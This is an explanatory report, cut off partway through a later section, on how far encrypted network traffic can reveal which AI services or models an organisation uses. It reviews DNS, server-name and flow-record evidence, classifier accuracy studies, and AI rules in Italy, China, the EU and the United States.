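# Can encrypted network traffic show regulators which AI services and models an organisation uses?

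## What does an encrypted connection still show, and to whom?

Traffic classification means deciding which application or service produced a network connection, usually without decrypting it. Internet providers and company network administrators do it routinely to plan capacity or spot intrusions, according to *Traffic Classification in an Increasingly Encrypted Web*, an article on machine-learning methods for the task. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such classifiers, adds lawful interception to these uses. Traffic classification has recently extended to AI services. Kentik, which sells network-monitoring software, offers operators a breakdown covering more than 35 of them. On Princeton University's campus network, Anthropic's chatbot Claude rose in nine months from the 73rd to the 20th largest service by outbound traffic, according to *Peeling Back the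 Layers* (Kitsul, 2026).

An organisation cannot use a remote AI model without sending packets to it, and other companies' equipment carries those packets. This is attractive to a regulator because a record of the use can exist even if the organisation has declared nothing and keeps poor records itself. Encryption hides the content of the messages but leaves a good deal else visible. How much depends on the stage of the connection and the observer's position on the network.

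### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee runs a program that summarises contracts. The program sends each contract to an AI company's API endpoint, the network address that software contacts to get a model's output.

The computer starts with only a hostname, the readable name of the server. It asks a Domain Name System (DNS) server to translate that name into an IP address, the number that routers use to deliver packets. Traditional DNS queries are unencrypted, so anyone on the path can read the hostname before the computer connects to the AI service. Newer forms of DNS encrypt the query, which hides it from the network but not from whoever runs the DNS server. A lookup shows only that a computer requested the address, and doesn't establish that it then sent any text to the service. Computers also store the answer for a while, so several requests in a row may produce a single lookup.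 A hostname can also be too general to identify the AI service. The internet company Cloudflare ranks AI services by DNS data, and the software developer Simon Willison suspects that its ranking undercounts Google's Gemini, since some people use Gemini under Google's general hostname.

Once the computer has an address, it opens a connection by exchanging three short packets that carry no content. An observer can then see the IP address and port number at each end, and the time. Sometimes the address is enough to identify the service. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for unapproved AI software on Windows computers. It recognises Anthropic's API by the address ranges Anthropic documents, without needing a domain name. Other AI services sit behind a content-delivery network, a company whose servers answer for many unrelated websites from the same addresses,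 so the address alone is weak evidence of which service was used.

The client next starts TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web and API connections. It sends a ClientHello message, which lists the protocol versions and ciphers the client supports and normally includes, in plain text, the server name (SNI), the hostname the client is connecting to. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, call the server name perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted, and their extension to the protocol can encrypt it. Where the name remains readable, many connections can be classified with a table that matches server names to services, with little need for machine learning.

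The ClientHello also lists the ciphers and extensions a program offers. These differ between programs, and fingerprinting methods such as JA3 and JA4 condense them into a short code. Canale and Soulis note that the code characterises the client library that opened the connection. It may help distinguish a script from a browser, but it does not identify the destination, because the same library can connect to an AI model or a weather service.

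Everything after the server's first reply is encrypted, including (in TLS 1.3) the certificate that proves the server's identity. When the program then sends the contract, an observer on the path cannot read it, the instruction that accompanies it, the customer's account key or the field that names the requested model. The observer can still count the bytes, and a forty-page contract makes a bigger upload than a one-line question. Rescorla (2026) writes in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". The standard lets software pad its messages to obscure their length, but it leaves the padding to the application, and Rescorla warns that strong defences add delay and extra traffic.

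In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with AI models and used unencrypted traffic from their own server to work out the stages of a request: handshake, prompt, processing and response. They found the same structure in encrypted traffic from commercial providers. The processing stage is a gap with hardly any packets, and its length is the time the user waits for the first response packet.

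The service usually sends its answer in pieces, as the model generates it. In the sessions that Nguyen and colleagues recorded, bursts of streamed text arrived at a median interval of about 10 milliseconds. Bouazizi (2026) points out in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* that a single piece of a streamed response may hold several tokens, the word fragments in which a language model produces text. Providers do not disclose how they pack tokens into packets, so an observer outside the connection cannot assume that each burst is one token. The observer therefore has only an indirect view of the inter-token time, the interval between successive pieces of text as the model generates them. However, Kitsul's measurements of ChatGPT suggest that the provider's serving software, rather than the network, determines the packet sizes, so those sizes still carry some information about the provider.

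A simple exchange with a language model does not stand out by volume. In *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source*, Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues (2025) sent 1,000 school mathematics questions to each of seven models and measured an average of 7,593 bytes for a question and its answer, which they compare to email and web browsing. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, produce more traffic. Bouazizi reports that a personal-assistant agent sent about 176 kilobytes and received about 354 kilobytes per turn, because its requests carry its accumulated context, standing instructions and tool definitions. The task that the test software gave the agent was only 144 bytes per turn.

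A person typing into ChatGPT in a browser produces more complicated traffic than the contract program does. Nguyen and colleagues saw one connection per API request but several at once from the browser. Kitsul compared the browser's plain-text view of ChatGPT sessions with the encrypted packets that the network operator has. Each turn of the conversation set off a fixed series of exchanges (a preparatory request, the streamed answer, status checks, preparation for a possible next turn), surrounded by a lot of start-up and bot-detection traffic. Individual turns were still identifiable in the encrypted packets, so an operator could count someone's questions without reading them.

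### Packets and flow records

What an observer can learn later depends on what somebody stored. Wickramasinghe and colleagues write a packet as p = (x, y, t). Here x is the "5-tuple" of source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol, y is the size in bytes, and t is the time. A full capture keeps every packet. A flow record is far cheaper. It covers one flow, meaning the packets exchanged between two addresses and ports during one connection, and typically holds the 5-tuple, the start and end times, and the total number of packets and bytes. (Wickramasinghe and colleagues treat each direction as a flow of its own and call the pair a session.)

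If an answer streams for thirty seconds, the flow record stores the duration and total traffic but not the timing of the 10-millisecond bursts, which can't be recovered later. An archive of flow records can therefore support a claim such as "this office contacted that address 400 times in March", but not any method that needs the size and timing of individual packets, as most attempts to recognise a particular model do.

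### Where the observer stands

The same request looks different from different places, and each place carries the traffic of a different crowd.

| Observation point | Readable there | Whose traffic passes |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | IP addresses, packet sizes and times; DNS queries and server names where these travel in plain text | Every subscriber, including households and unrelated firms |
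| Organisation's gateway, no decryption | The same, plus the internal address of each computer | Staff and visitors on the office network |
| Organisation's gateway, with decryption | Also prompts, answers and the model named in a request | The same people, private browsing included unless the organisation exempts it |
| Cloud host | Addresses and volumes for each rented server; content only where the host itself ends the encryption | All the host's customers and the users of their services |
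| AI provider | Prompts, answers, the model used and the customer's account | All customers of that provider, and nobody else |

An office usually shares one or a few public addresses among all its computers, so the internet provider can tie a connection to the organisation but rarely to an employee. That may be enough for a regulator investigating the organisation. But the provider's equipment also carries the traffic of thousands of people who have nothing to do with the inquiry.

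The gateway is the point where the organisation's network meets the internet, so traffic seen there can be narrowed to people on the premises. Commercial products already search gateway logs for cloud applications by matching them against a catalogue. Canale and Soulis cite Microsoft's catalogue, which lists more than 31,000 applications and cannot be used to discover one that is missing from it. They also describe four limits of gateway logs. The logs record the connection but not the program that made it, so an approved application and an employee's unapproved script look alike if both call the same provider. Laptops spend much of their time on other networks, where the gateway does not log their connections. A model running on the laptop itself sends no outside traffic. Encryption is also beginning to hide server names.

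An organisation can decrypt traffic at its gateway by installing its own certificate on every computer it manages, which makes those computers trust whatever its proxy server presents. When an employee's program contacts the AI service, the proxy answers in the service's place, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service. TLS still protects the data on both connections, but the proxy can read it because it is one end of each. Nguyen and colleagues observe that such a proxy recovers the text of a response over time but not the way that text appeared as packets on the network, so a regulator who wants both has to record both. An internet provider ordinarily cannot decrypt traffic this way because it cannot install certificates on its subscribers' machines.

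How much a cloud host can read depends on who ends the encryption. Rescorla and colleagues describe two arrangements for a company that receives connections on behalf of other people's websites. In the first, the company's own server ends the TLS connection, so the company can read the content. In the second, the company passes the connection to a server that someone else controls, so the company can read only the unencrypted parts of the handshake. A regulator that asks a host for "the traffic" could therefore get very different data depending on the arrangement.

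The AI provider has the fullest view, but only of the requests it receives, and many organisations do not connect to it directly. Aggregators such as OpenRouter resell hundreds of models from many providers through a single API. An organisation that uses an aggregator sends it all its requests, whichever model they are for. The AI provider's customer is then the aggregator, and the provider may never learn the organisation's name.

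### The service, the model and the organisation's own server

"Which AI does this organisation use?" can mean several things, and traffic evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

Service identification means working out which provider or product a connection goes to. Much of this relies on addresses and server names. *From Prompts to Packets* (Montieri, Nascita and Pescapè, 2025) studied AI service traffic, including 60 hours from the Android apps of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini.

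Server names are of little help in identifying which model produced a response. Providers commonly offer several models at one endpoint, and the request that selects the model is encrypted. The same model may also be available from its developer, a cloud platform and an aggregator, under three different names. Researchers therefore look at patterns in the traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) computes 176 statistics from the direction, length and timing of encrypted packets to distinguish ten downloadable language models.

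An organisation can also download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) and perform inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, on its own server. If every user is in the same building, no packet of the conversation reaches the internet provider. If outside users connect, the connections come in to the organisation's address instead of going out from it, and the evidence is in what its server sends back.

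### How to read an accuracy figure

Researchers test a classifier on traffic whose true source they know. In a closed-world test, every sample belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. The benchmark just described mostly uses traffic from its ten models, so it doesn't test how the classifier handles an eleventh. An open-world test also includes kinds of traffic that were not in the training data, which are common on real networks. Closed-world scores therefore generally overstate how well a method would work in practice.

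Tests can also unintentionally overstate how well a classifier works. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that most of the encrypted-traffic classifiers they reviewed had used unencrypted traffic, because the researchers relied on old datasets. In 348 experiments, they hid parts of the input from leading classifiers and showed how design oversights lead to overfitting. A classifier can learn values that software chose at random for one recorded session, so it does well on the test but fails on new traffic.

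Suppose 1,000 connections pass through a gateway, and 100 of them go to AI services. A classifier flags 135 connections as AI traffic, 90 correctly and 45 wrongly.

- **Recall** is the share of true cases flagged: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of innocent cases flagged: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are true: 90 of 135, or about 67%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives about 0.77.

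Accuracy, the share of all connections sorted correctly, is 94.5% in this example, but a program that never flags anything would score 90%. For an organisation facing an inspection, precision is the figure that matters, and one in three of these flags is false. Precision also depends on how common the real cases are. If only 10 of the 1,000 connections had gone to AI services, the same recall and false-positive rate would have produced about nine correct flags and fifty wrong ones.

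## What would a regulator need to find out?

Most organisations in most countries can legally contact ChatGPT, so proof that one did helps a regulator only where a rule depends on that contact. Most AI rules depend on other facts, such as a system's purpose or who owns the company that rents the computers.

### Bans on a named service

Network traffic is best suited to checking compliance with bans on a single product. In early 2025 several governments barred their officials from using DeepSeek, the chatbot of a Chinese company of the same name. Texas banned it on state-issued devices, and Australia told federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. To enforce such a ban, an inspector has to prove that a government device connected to the service or has its app installed. Service identification is meant to find those connections, and the government is well placed to use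 it because it runs the network and owns the devices.

It is less clear what counts as using DeepSeek. The company's models are open-weight, so an agency can run one on its own server or rent one from an American cloud company without contacting DeepSeek. That may be acceptable if the ban is meant to keep official data out of China. If the ban is aimed at the model itself, an observer who watches only for traffic to DeepSeek's addresses will miss the violation.

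Italy's order against DeepSeek binds the provider, not its users. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Italian data protection authority (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali) ordered two DeepSeek companies to "definitively limit" their processing of personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. An Italian firm whose staff still use the chatbot does not break this order, though it may have data-protection duties of its own.

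On 28 January 2025 the Garante announced that it had sent DeepSeek questions, and it gave the companies 20 days to answer. They answered the next day. They said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the local app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to them. The Garante therefore had to establish that DeepSeek did serve people in Italy. It checked and found that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked and people who had registered earlier could still use the service. The Garante took several of its other findings from the privacy policy, which was available only in English and stated that the company stored user data in China.

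Opening the website was quicker than counting connections from Italian addresses to DeepSeek's servers. The count would have supported the same conclusion, because a chatbot has to process a question to answer it.

### China's filing requirement

Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, China requires providers of certain generative AI services to file with the authorities before offering them to the public. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), the requirement covers services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", which broadly means services that could influence what many people think or do. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the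 national internet regulator, had registered 439 services by 30 June 2025, and that local offices had recorded another 233 applications that call an already registered model through an API.

To show a breach, the regulator must establish that a service is available to people in China, falls within the covered category, and is missing from the list. It can check the list in minutes and can usually test public access by opening the site. It is often harder to find out which model an app uses. An app that calls a registered model needs only a local record, but the same app breaks the rules if it passes its users' questions to a foreign model. The user's internet provider sees only the connection to the app. Only someone who can observe the app server's own traffic, such as its hosting company, could see the server connect to OpenAI, and only if the operator did not route the connection through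 an intermediary.

China's only well-described penalty for this conduct was against such a go-between. In 2024 the CAC's Chongqing branch named a small company, Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites and offered access to ChatGPT without a safety assessment. Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that the regulator summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable the access at once. The studio was one of several website operators that Chinese authorities punished in the first half of that year. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports a further round of penalties against four providers.

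These penalties fell on people who offered a service. Feng also writes that some developers and companies used virtual private networks to reach unregistered foreign services, but reports no penalty against a business just for being a customer. A traffic record of a Chinese company contacting ChatGPT would be evidence about a customer rather than a provider.

Some other Chinese cases are not relevant here, although they involve AI services. China's market regulator fined Shanghai Shangyun Internet Technology 62,692.70 yuan (about $9,000) over a ChatGPT service on the messaging app WeChat, according to Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*. The offence was unfair competition, because the company had passed its product off as the official Chinese version. To prove that, the regulator needed the sales page but did not need to know which model answered the questions.

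Shanghai and national campaigns have produced much larger figures, but these don't separate unfiled services from other offences. Shanghai's 2025 campaign covered six types of violation, including unregistered AI services, and took down about 2,700 non-compliant AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). A national campaign followed in April 2026, with targets including registration compliance, disinformation and harm to minors, according to the government website gov.cn. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July.

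According to the same bulletin, seven generative AI services that run on mobile phones had completed their filing. The Chinese register therefore already includes services that, like a model on a laptop, may leave no network traffic to observe.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use one in their work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and moved several deadlines.

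The AI Act's original list of prohibited practices has applied since 2 February 2025, and its chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Most of the transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026. Two new prohibitions, on generating sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images, took effect on 2 December 2026. On the same day, a grace period ended for older systems that did not yet mark their output as AI-generated. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives later start dates for most of the duties on "high-risk" systems, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a regulator could not act under most of the high-risk rules, even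 if it knew every company that uses AI to choose its staff.

A stand-alone system is high-risk because of its intended use. The listed areas include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Suppose a recruitment firm sends 500 CVs to a general-purpose model. Asking the model to rank the applicants is a listed use, but asking it to put the CVs into a common layout probably isn't. The hostname is the same in both cases, and the uploads are nearly the same size. The answers may differ in length, but a short answer could be a rank or an error message.

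For AI built into products, the test can depend on the provider's documents. Under the amended law, the test is whether a component has a safety function, which depends on the purpose the provider has determined for it. Software that only assists the user or improves performance has no safety function. The same model could therefore have a safety function in one machine but not in another, even if both run it on the same sensor data.

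Under the new prohibition on intimate images, even the content may not show whether a deployer broke the rule. The regulation's recitals forbid a deployer to use an AI system "for the purpose of" generating such material. They exclude accidental generation and lawful use of a system that lacks the safeguards it should have had. For intimate images of adults, they also exclude unrealistic depictions and images to which the person shown has consented. An investigator who decrypted the connection and saw the image would still have to find out whether that person had consented.

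Some services, however, have only one purpose, so a connection to one of them can indicate why it was used. A connection to a website that only undresses people in photographs is good evidence of why somebody visited it, and a connection to a supplier of CV-screening software suggests recruitment. Such traffic could give an investigator a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove what the service was used for, since the visitor may have been a journalist or may have left before uploading anything. Connections to general-purpose services don't indicate the purpose, because these services use the same address for every purpose.

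The transparency duties require chatbots to be identified as chatbots and certain synthetic content to carry a mark. An inspector can check the disclosure by talking to the chatbot and the mark by examining the content. Providers of general-purpose models must keep records of how they made the models, whoever their customers are.

Using any AI system is almost enough by itself to trigger the duty on deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though the 2026 amendments softened its wording. Evidence that an organisation regularly uses an AI service therefore helps show that the duty applies. It doesn't show a breach, because that depends on what training the organisation provided. Traffic from the office network also doesn't distinguish the organisation's own use from an employee's personal use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe.

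The Act also has a register, which lists systems rather than servers. Providers who claim that a system in one of the listed areas is exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in an EU database, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. To catch a missing entry, the regulator has to know that the system exists and what it is for, and finding the server it runs on would not establish either.

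### The American rule on remote computing

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible, took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026.

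The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to have a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such a customer after receiving the chips. Operators that had already done so before the rule was published have 90 days to obtain a licence.

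Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

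A prosecutor would have to prove how much chip capacity a customer could use, who ultimately owns that customer, and what the exporter or operator knew. The customer's purpose can also matter, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

Traffic is poor evidence of nearly all of this. The test is where a company has its headquarters, but an IP address shows at best where a connection comes from, which would be Singapore for a Chinese firm's subsidiary there and China for an American firm's Shanghai office. The TPP figure describes the chips' maximum performance, whether or not they are in use.

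Traffic could be relevant to two smaller points. First, the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Heavy, continuous traffic between two sites would be some evidence of this. Second, under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so an operator that had watched large volumes of data flow to a Chinese company's offices might find it hard to claim ignorance.

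The rule relies on companies to examine their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. An earlier rule, from January 2026, took a similar approach to chips the United States allows into China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the importer must vet its own customers and keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.

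### Licences for large-scale inference

The American rule licenses the supply of chips, both for running models and for training them. A licence or register for inference itself would instead require an operator to declare that it runs models above some scale. How the law measured scale would determine what an inspector had to prove.

If the threshold were a number of chips, the regulator would need to count them all, including those in idle servers, which send no traffic. If the threshold were the computing used, the regulator would need to know which model the organisation ran. A common approximation is that generating text takes 2 × N × T operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and T is the number of tokens. Generating a billion tokens therefore takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations with a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token and about 8 × 10²⁰,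 fifty times as many, with one that uses 400 billion. The text that crosses the network is about the same size in both cases.

A threshold based on the number of users or the volume of output would be easier for an outside observer to check, since both leave some trace in a server's traffic. But it would be a worse measure of computing power, if that is what the law is meant to control.

### What traffic could contribute to each rule

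The last column of the table assumes an ideal observer, with complete packet records and a classifier that never errs.

| Rule | Fact to prove | Detail needed | Could traffic carry it in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek on government devices | A device used the service or has the app | Service, device | Yes for connections to DeepSeek; no for a copy of the model run elsewhere |
| Italian order against DeepSeek | The companies still process data of people in Italy | Service, users' location | Largely: continued use from Italy implies processing |
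| Chinese filing requirement | The public can use a covered service that is not on the list | Service, public access, sometimes the model | Partly: incoming users and links to a foreign provider |
| EU ban on generating intimate images | The deployer used AI for that purpose, without consent | Purpose, output | No, though a single-purpose service is a clue |
| EU high-risk duties | The system's intended purpose is a listed one, and a duty was neglected | Purpose, internal records | No, with the same exception |
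| EU transparency duties | A disclosure or mark is missing | Output | No |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | The provider's documentation falls short | Model, provider's records | No |
| EU AI literacy duty | The organisation uses AI and did too little for its staff | Any use at work, training records | The use, but not the neglect |
| US rule on remote computing | A party knew that chips above the threshold would serve a covered company | Account, ownership, amount of computing, purpose | Hardly: links between sites and hints of knowledge |
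| Licence for inference | An unlicensed operator exceeds the threshold | Operator, amount of computing, often the model | Weakly, unless the threshold is users or output |

A regulator can enforce only the device ban by identifying the service alone, and only if the ban targets DeepSeek's own servers. The EU's rules on use depend mainly on the purpose of that use, which even a perfect classifier could not determine because it is not in the metadata.

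### Whether regulators have used traffic classification

No regulator in these cases reports having used traffic classification to enforce an AI rule, and none of the rules proposes it. In its order, the Garante said it had checked app stores, a QR code and a website. The American agency leaves the checking to exporters and data centres, which have to know their customers.

It is less clear how Chinese officials found offenders, because the published accounts rarely explain it. Some platforms in Shanghai opened channels for reporting harmful AI content, so complaints may have been one source. China filters foreign websites at the network level, which involves recognising where a connection is going, but only for long enough to drop the connection. The Chongqing regulator needed a named operator and a service offered to the public, and it could find both on the studio's websites.

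## How reliably can an observer tell which AI service is being contacted?

A government that has banned DeepSeek from its devices has to pick out connections to DeepSeek from the other traffic on its network. The simplest method is to look up each connection's hostname or address in a list. If the hostname is readable and only one service uses it, the identification is almost certain. Researchers have also tried, with less success, to recognise services by the software that opened the connection and by the packets.

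### Lists of hostnames and addresses

Compiling the list takes some work. The catalogue that Canale and Soulis built for their detector has 184 entries, of which only 28 cover web assistants such as ChatGPT and 50 cover model providers. Most of the rest cover aggregators, developer tools and companies that run open-weight models for their customers. An entry can be an exact hostname, an ending that many hostnames share, or a range of addresses. Shared endings are needed because some providers give each customer a separate hostname, as Microsoft does for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Lists also go out of date. An earlier version of this one had the IPv4 addresses of Anthropic's API but not the newer IPv6 ones.

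Hu, Mahmood and colleagues at New York University applied a much shorter list of hostnames to real traffic in *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens* (2025). For three weeks, student volunteers sent their phone and laptop traffic through a university server, which logged hostnames, times and volumes. The team identified the hostnames of AI tools from Apple's App Privacy Reports, which show the domains that each iPhone app contacts. Of 27.2 million flows from 203 devices, 1.32 million (4.9%) matched an AI service.

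Much of that 4.9% may come from people searching the web. Google shows Gemini-written summaries in its search results, so the team counted traffic to Google's main domain as a sign of Gemini use. On the 15 devices for which the study gives a breakdown, they recorded about 588,000 contacts with "Gemini" and about 50,000 with all the other AI tools combined. Hu and colleagues noticed the problem and left Gemini out of their usage totals, but the 4.9% includes it.

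The network-monitoring company Kentik instead counts Gemini's answers inside Google Search as ordinary search traffic, so its Gemini figures cover only direct use (Madory, 2026, *Shifting Streams and AI Surges*). Either choice is defensible, because the hostname is the same whether or not a model wrote part of the page. A regulator therefore could not tell from connections to Google's search page whether an office uses Gemini.

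### How operators match names to flow records

An internet provider can link traffic to an AI service by combining two records it may already keep, without reading the server name in every handshake. When a subscriber's computer looks up a chatbot's hostname, the provider's DNS server can log the query and the address it returned. The router separately produces a flow record showing that the subscriber exchanged data with that address. Software then matches the two records and labels the flow with the chatbot's name.

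Kentik identifies AI services by matching traffic to DNS lookups. Its breakdown covers 28 providers and does not inspect the contents of packets, according to Basile in *Introducing AI Platform Traffic Visibility in Kentik*. The matching fails if the subscriber uses a DNS server other than their internet provider's, or if the computer still has the answer from an earlier lookup. Kentik labels such flows statistically, which the company says brings the share of all traffic it can classify to 90–95% or more. That figure measures how much traffic gets a label, and Basile does not give an error rate for the labels, either overall or for any AI service.

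Connections sometimes rely on stored DNS answers that have passed their expiry time, which makes it harder to tell which service is being contacted. *Internet Service Usage and Delivery As Seen From a Residential Network* (Yu, Koch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was true of 14% of connections from Columbia University's off-campus apartments. An operator that discards each lookup when it expires will fail to label those connections. If it keeps lookups for longer, it may attach an old name to an address now used by another service.

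Such systems are good at showing trends. Using data from American internet providers that had agreed to share it, Madory estimates that between late January and late April 2026, flows per second grew about 3.1-fold for Claude, 2.1-fold for ChatGPT and 1.4-fold for Gemini. He trusts these relative changes more than the absolute levels.

In 2024 Lyu, Wang and Sivaraman used server names to track AI services on a campus network. Montieri and colleagues knew of no other study of the network behaviour of AI apps before their own. Princeton instead ranked services by outbound traffic volume, and Claude rose to 20th place.

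Claude's apparent use relative to ChatGPT depends on the measure. In Kentik's data for late April, Claude had 38% as many flows as ChatGPT but only 27% as many distinct customer addresses. Flow counts also don't measure how many questions users ask. Kitsul, at Princeton, found that ChatGPT's website sends the model's answers over a single long-lasting connection, so one flow could cover an afternoon of conversation.

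A few mislabelled flows barely change a network planner's estimate of traffic growth, but a single one may lead a regulator to falsely accuse an organisation.

### Fingerprints of the client software

If neither the hostname nor the address identifies the service, an observer may still have the JA3 or JA4 code of the program that opened the connection. Websites use these codes to spot bots. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth (2026)* gives the example of a visitor that claims to be Chrome on an iPhone but whose handshake comes from a different library, which strongly suggests impersonation or automation.

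A JA4 code describes the client rather than the destination, so it doesn't identify a service such as ChatGPT. The code can also vary for a single client. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot (2026)*, a study of AI agents that browse the web, found that one tool can produce several JA4 codes, depending on the transport protocol and the state of the TLS session.

Canale and Soulis showed why the destination matters in an experiment with small programs that behaved like AI agents. Each program contacted a model provider every few seconds and ran commands on the computer. They then pointed three of the same programs at ordinary services, such as the public index of Python packages. These "behavioural twins" ran the same code as the agents and had the same connection pattern, so a client fingerprint could not be expected to separate them. Two detection rules based only on the program's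 behaviour flagged all three twins as agents, while the detector that also checked the remote service's identity flagged none.

A fingerprint is more useful once the observer knows the destination. If a connection to an AI provider comes from a Python library instead of a browser, someone has probably written or installed a program that uses the service, and an inspector could ask what the program does.

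### Telling three chatbot apps apart

*From Prompts to Packets* is the most detailed public test on chatbot traffic. Montieri and colleagues had researchers and students use the Android apps of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on two phones between October 2024 and June 2025. Each 15-minute session covered either text or images, and the team collected 20 hours of traffic per app. They labelled each connection using the phones' own logs, which showed which app had opened it. The recordings are public as the *MIRAGE-GenAI-2025 Dataset*.

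The apps contacted quite different hostnames:

| App | Main hostnames in text sessions (share of the app's connections) | Hostnames that carried most data in image sessions (share of volume) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | `android.chat.openai.com` (76%), `browser-intake-datadoghq.com` (11%), `ab.chatgpt.com` (7%) | `files.oaiusercontent.com` (61%) |
| Copilot | `gateway-copilot.bingviz.microsoftapp.net` (35%), `in.appcenter.ms` (27%), `copilot.microsoft.com` (14%) | Four image servers under `mm.bing.net` (80%) |
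| Gemini | `geller-pa.googleapis.com` (56%), `proactivebackend-pa.googleapis.com` (9%), Google's main website (7%) | `lh3.googleusercontent.com` (92%) |

Among the hostnames that made up more than 1% of an app's connections, only an error-reporting service appeared for more than one app. Montieri and colleagues conclude that server names could help tell the apps apart. This is true of these three apps, but some of the names would be poor evidence on an office network. `copilot.microsoft.com` names the product, but the Bing image servers also supply pictures for ordinary searches, and the Datadog address belongs to an analytics company with many other customers. The Copilot app also contacted Microsoft Graph, a general interface to Microsoft's services, which Canale and Soulis used as one of the non-AI destinations in their experiment.

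The team then trained a neural network to name the app behind each connection, and it reached an average F1 of 91.7%. Its input was the first 512 bytes that the two sides exchanged, which include the server name where it is visible, so the result does not show how well packet sizes and times alone would identify an app.

To find out how much depended on the server name, the team replaced it with zeros and ran the same network again. F1 fell to 71.4%, with large differences between the five repetitions (a standard deviation of about 9 points). Almost all of the loss was in one app:

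| App | Recall with the server name | Recall with the name masked |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89.7% | 89.5% |
| Copilot | 97.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemini | 88.8% | 89.2% |

With the name masked, the classifier labelled 29% of Copilot's connections as Gemini and 19% as ChatGPT. Recall for Gemini looks good, but precision was poor. The dataset has about two and a half times as many Copilot connections as Gemini ones, so the published figures imply that about half of the connections labelled "Gemini" came from another app.

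The masked result may understate what is possible, because the team hid the server names only after training. A network trained without them would have had to learn from the other bytes and might have done better.

A more serious limitation is that the test included only three apps and no other traffic. The classifier would have labelled a connection to Claude, DeepSeek or a bank as one of those three. Even the 91.7% figure therefore doesn't show how well the method would pick out chatbot traffic from everything else an office does online.

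Some evidence suggests that the traffic itself is distinctive. In ten hours of text sessions, ChatGPT's app exchanged 1,573 megabytes, compared with 55 for Copilot and 67 for Gemini. Montieri and colleagues also sent the same prompts and answers through WhatsApp and Telegram, which produced much less traffic than the chatbots. But they used those recordings only for comparison and did not test whether the classifier could tell chatbots from messaging apps. ChatGPT's high volume probably comes from the way its app receives long answers in pieces, which OpenAI could change in an update. The experiment did not test the effect of updates either, because the team used the same app versions throughout the nine months.

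### A larger test on a national network

*Encrypted traffic classification* (Luxemburk, Hynek and Čejka, 2023) gives a better idea of what happens to a classifier over time. The study used 153 million flows from the backbone of CESNET2, the Czech research and education network, which has more than half a million users. All the flows used QUIC, a newer transport protocol that always encrypts its contents. Gemini's app used QUIC for about 60% of its connections in image sessions. QUIC also scrambles the handshake, but any observer can work out the key, so the team could recover the server names and use them as the correct answers. The flows covered 102 services, 27 of them Google's.

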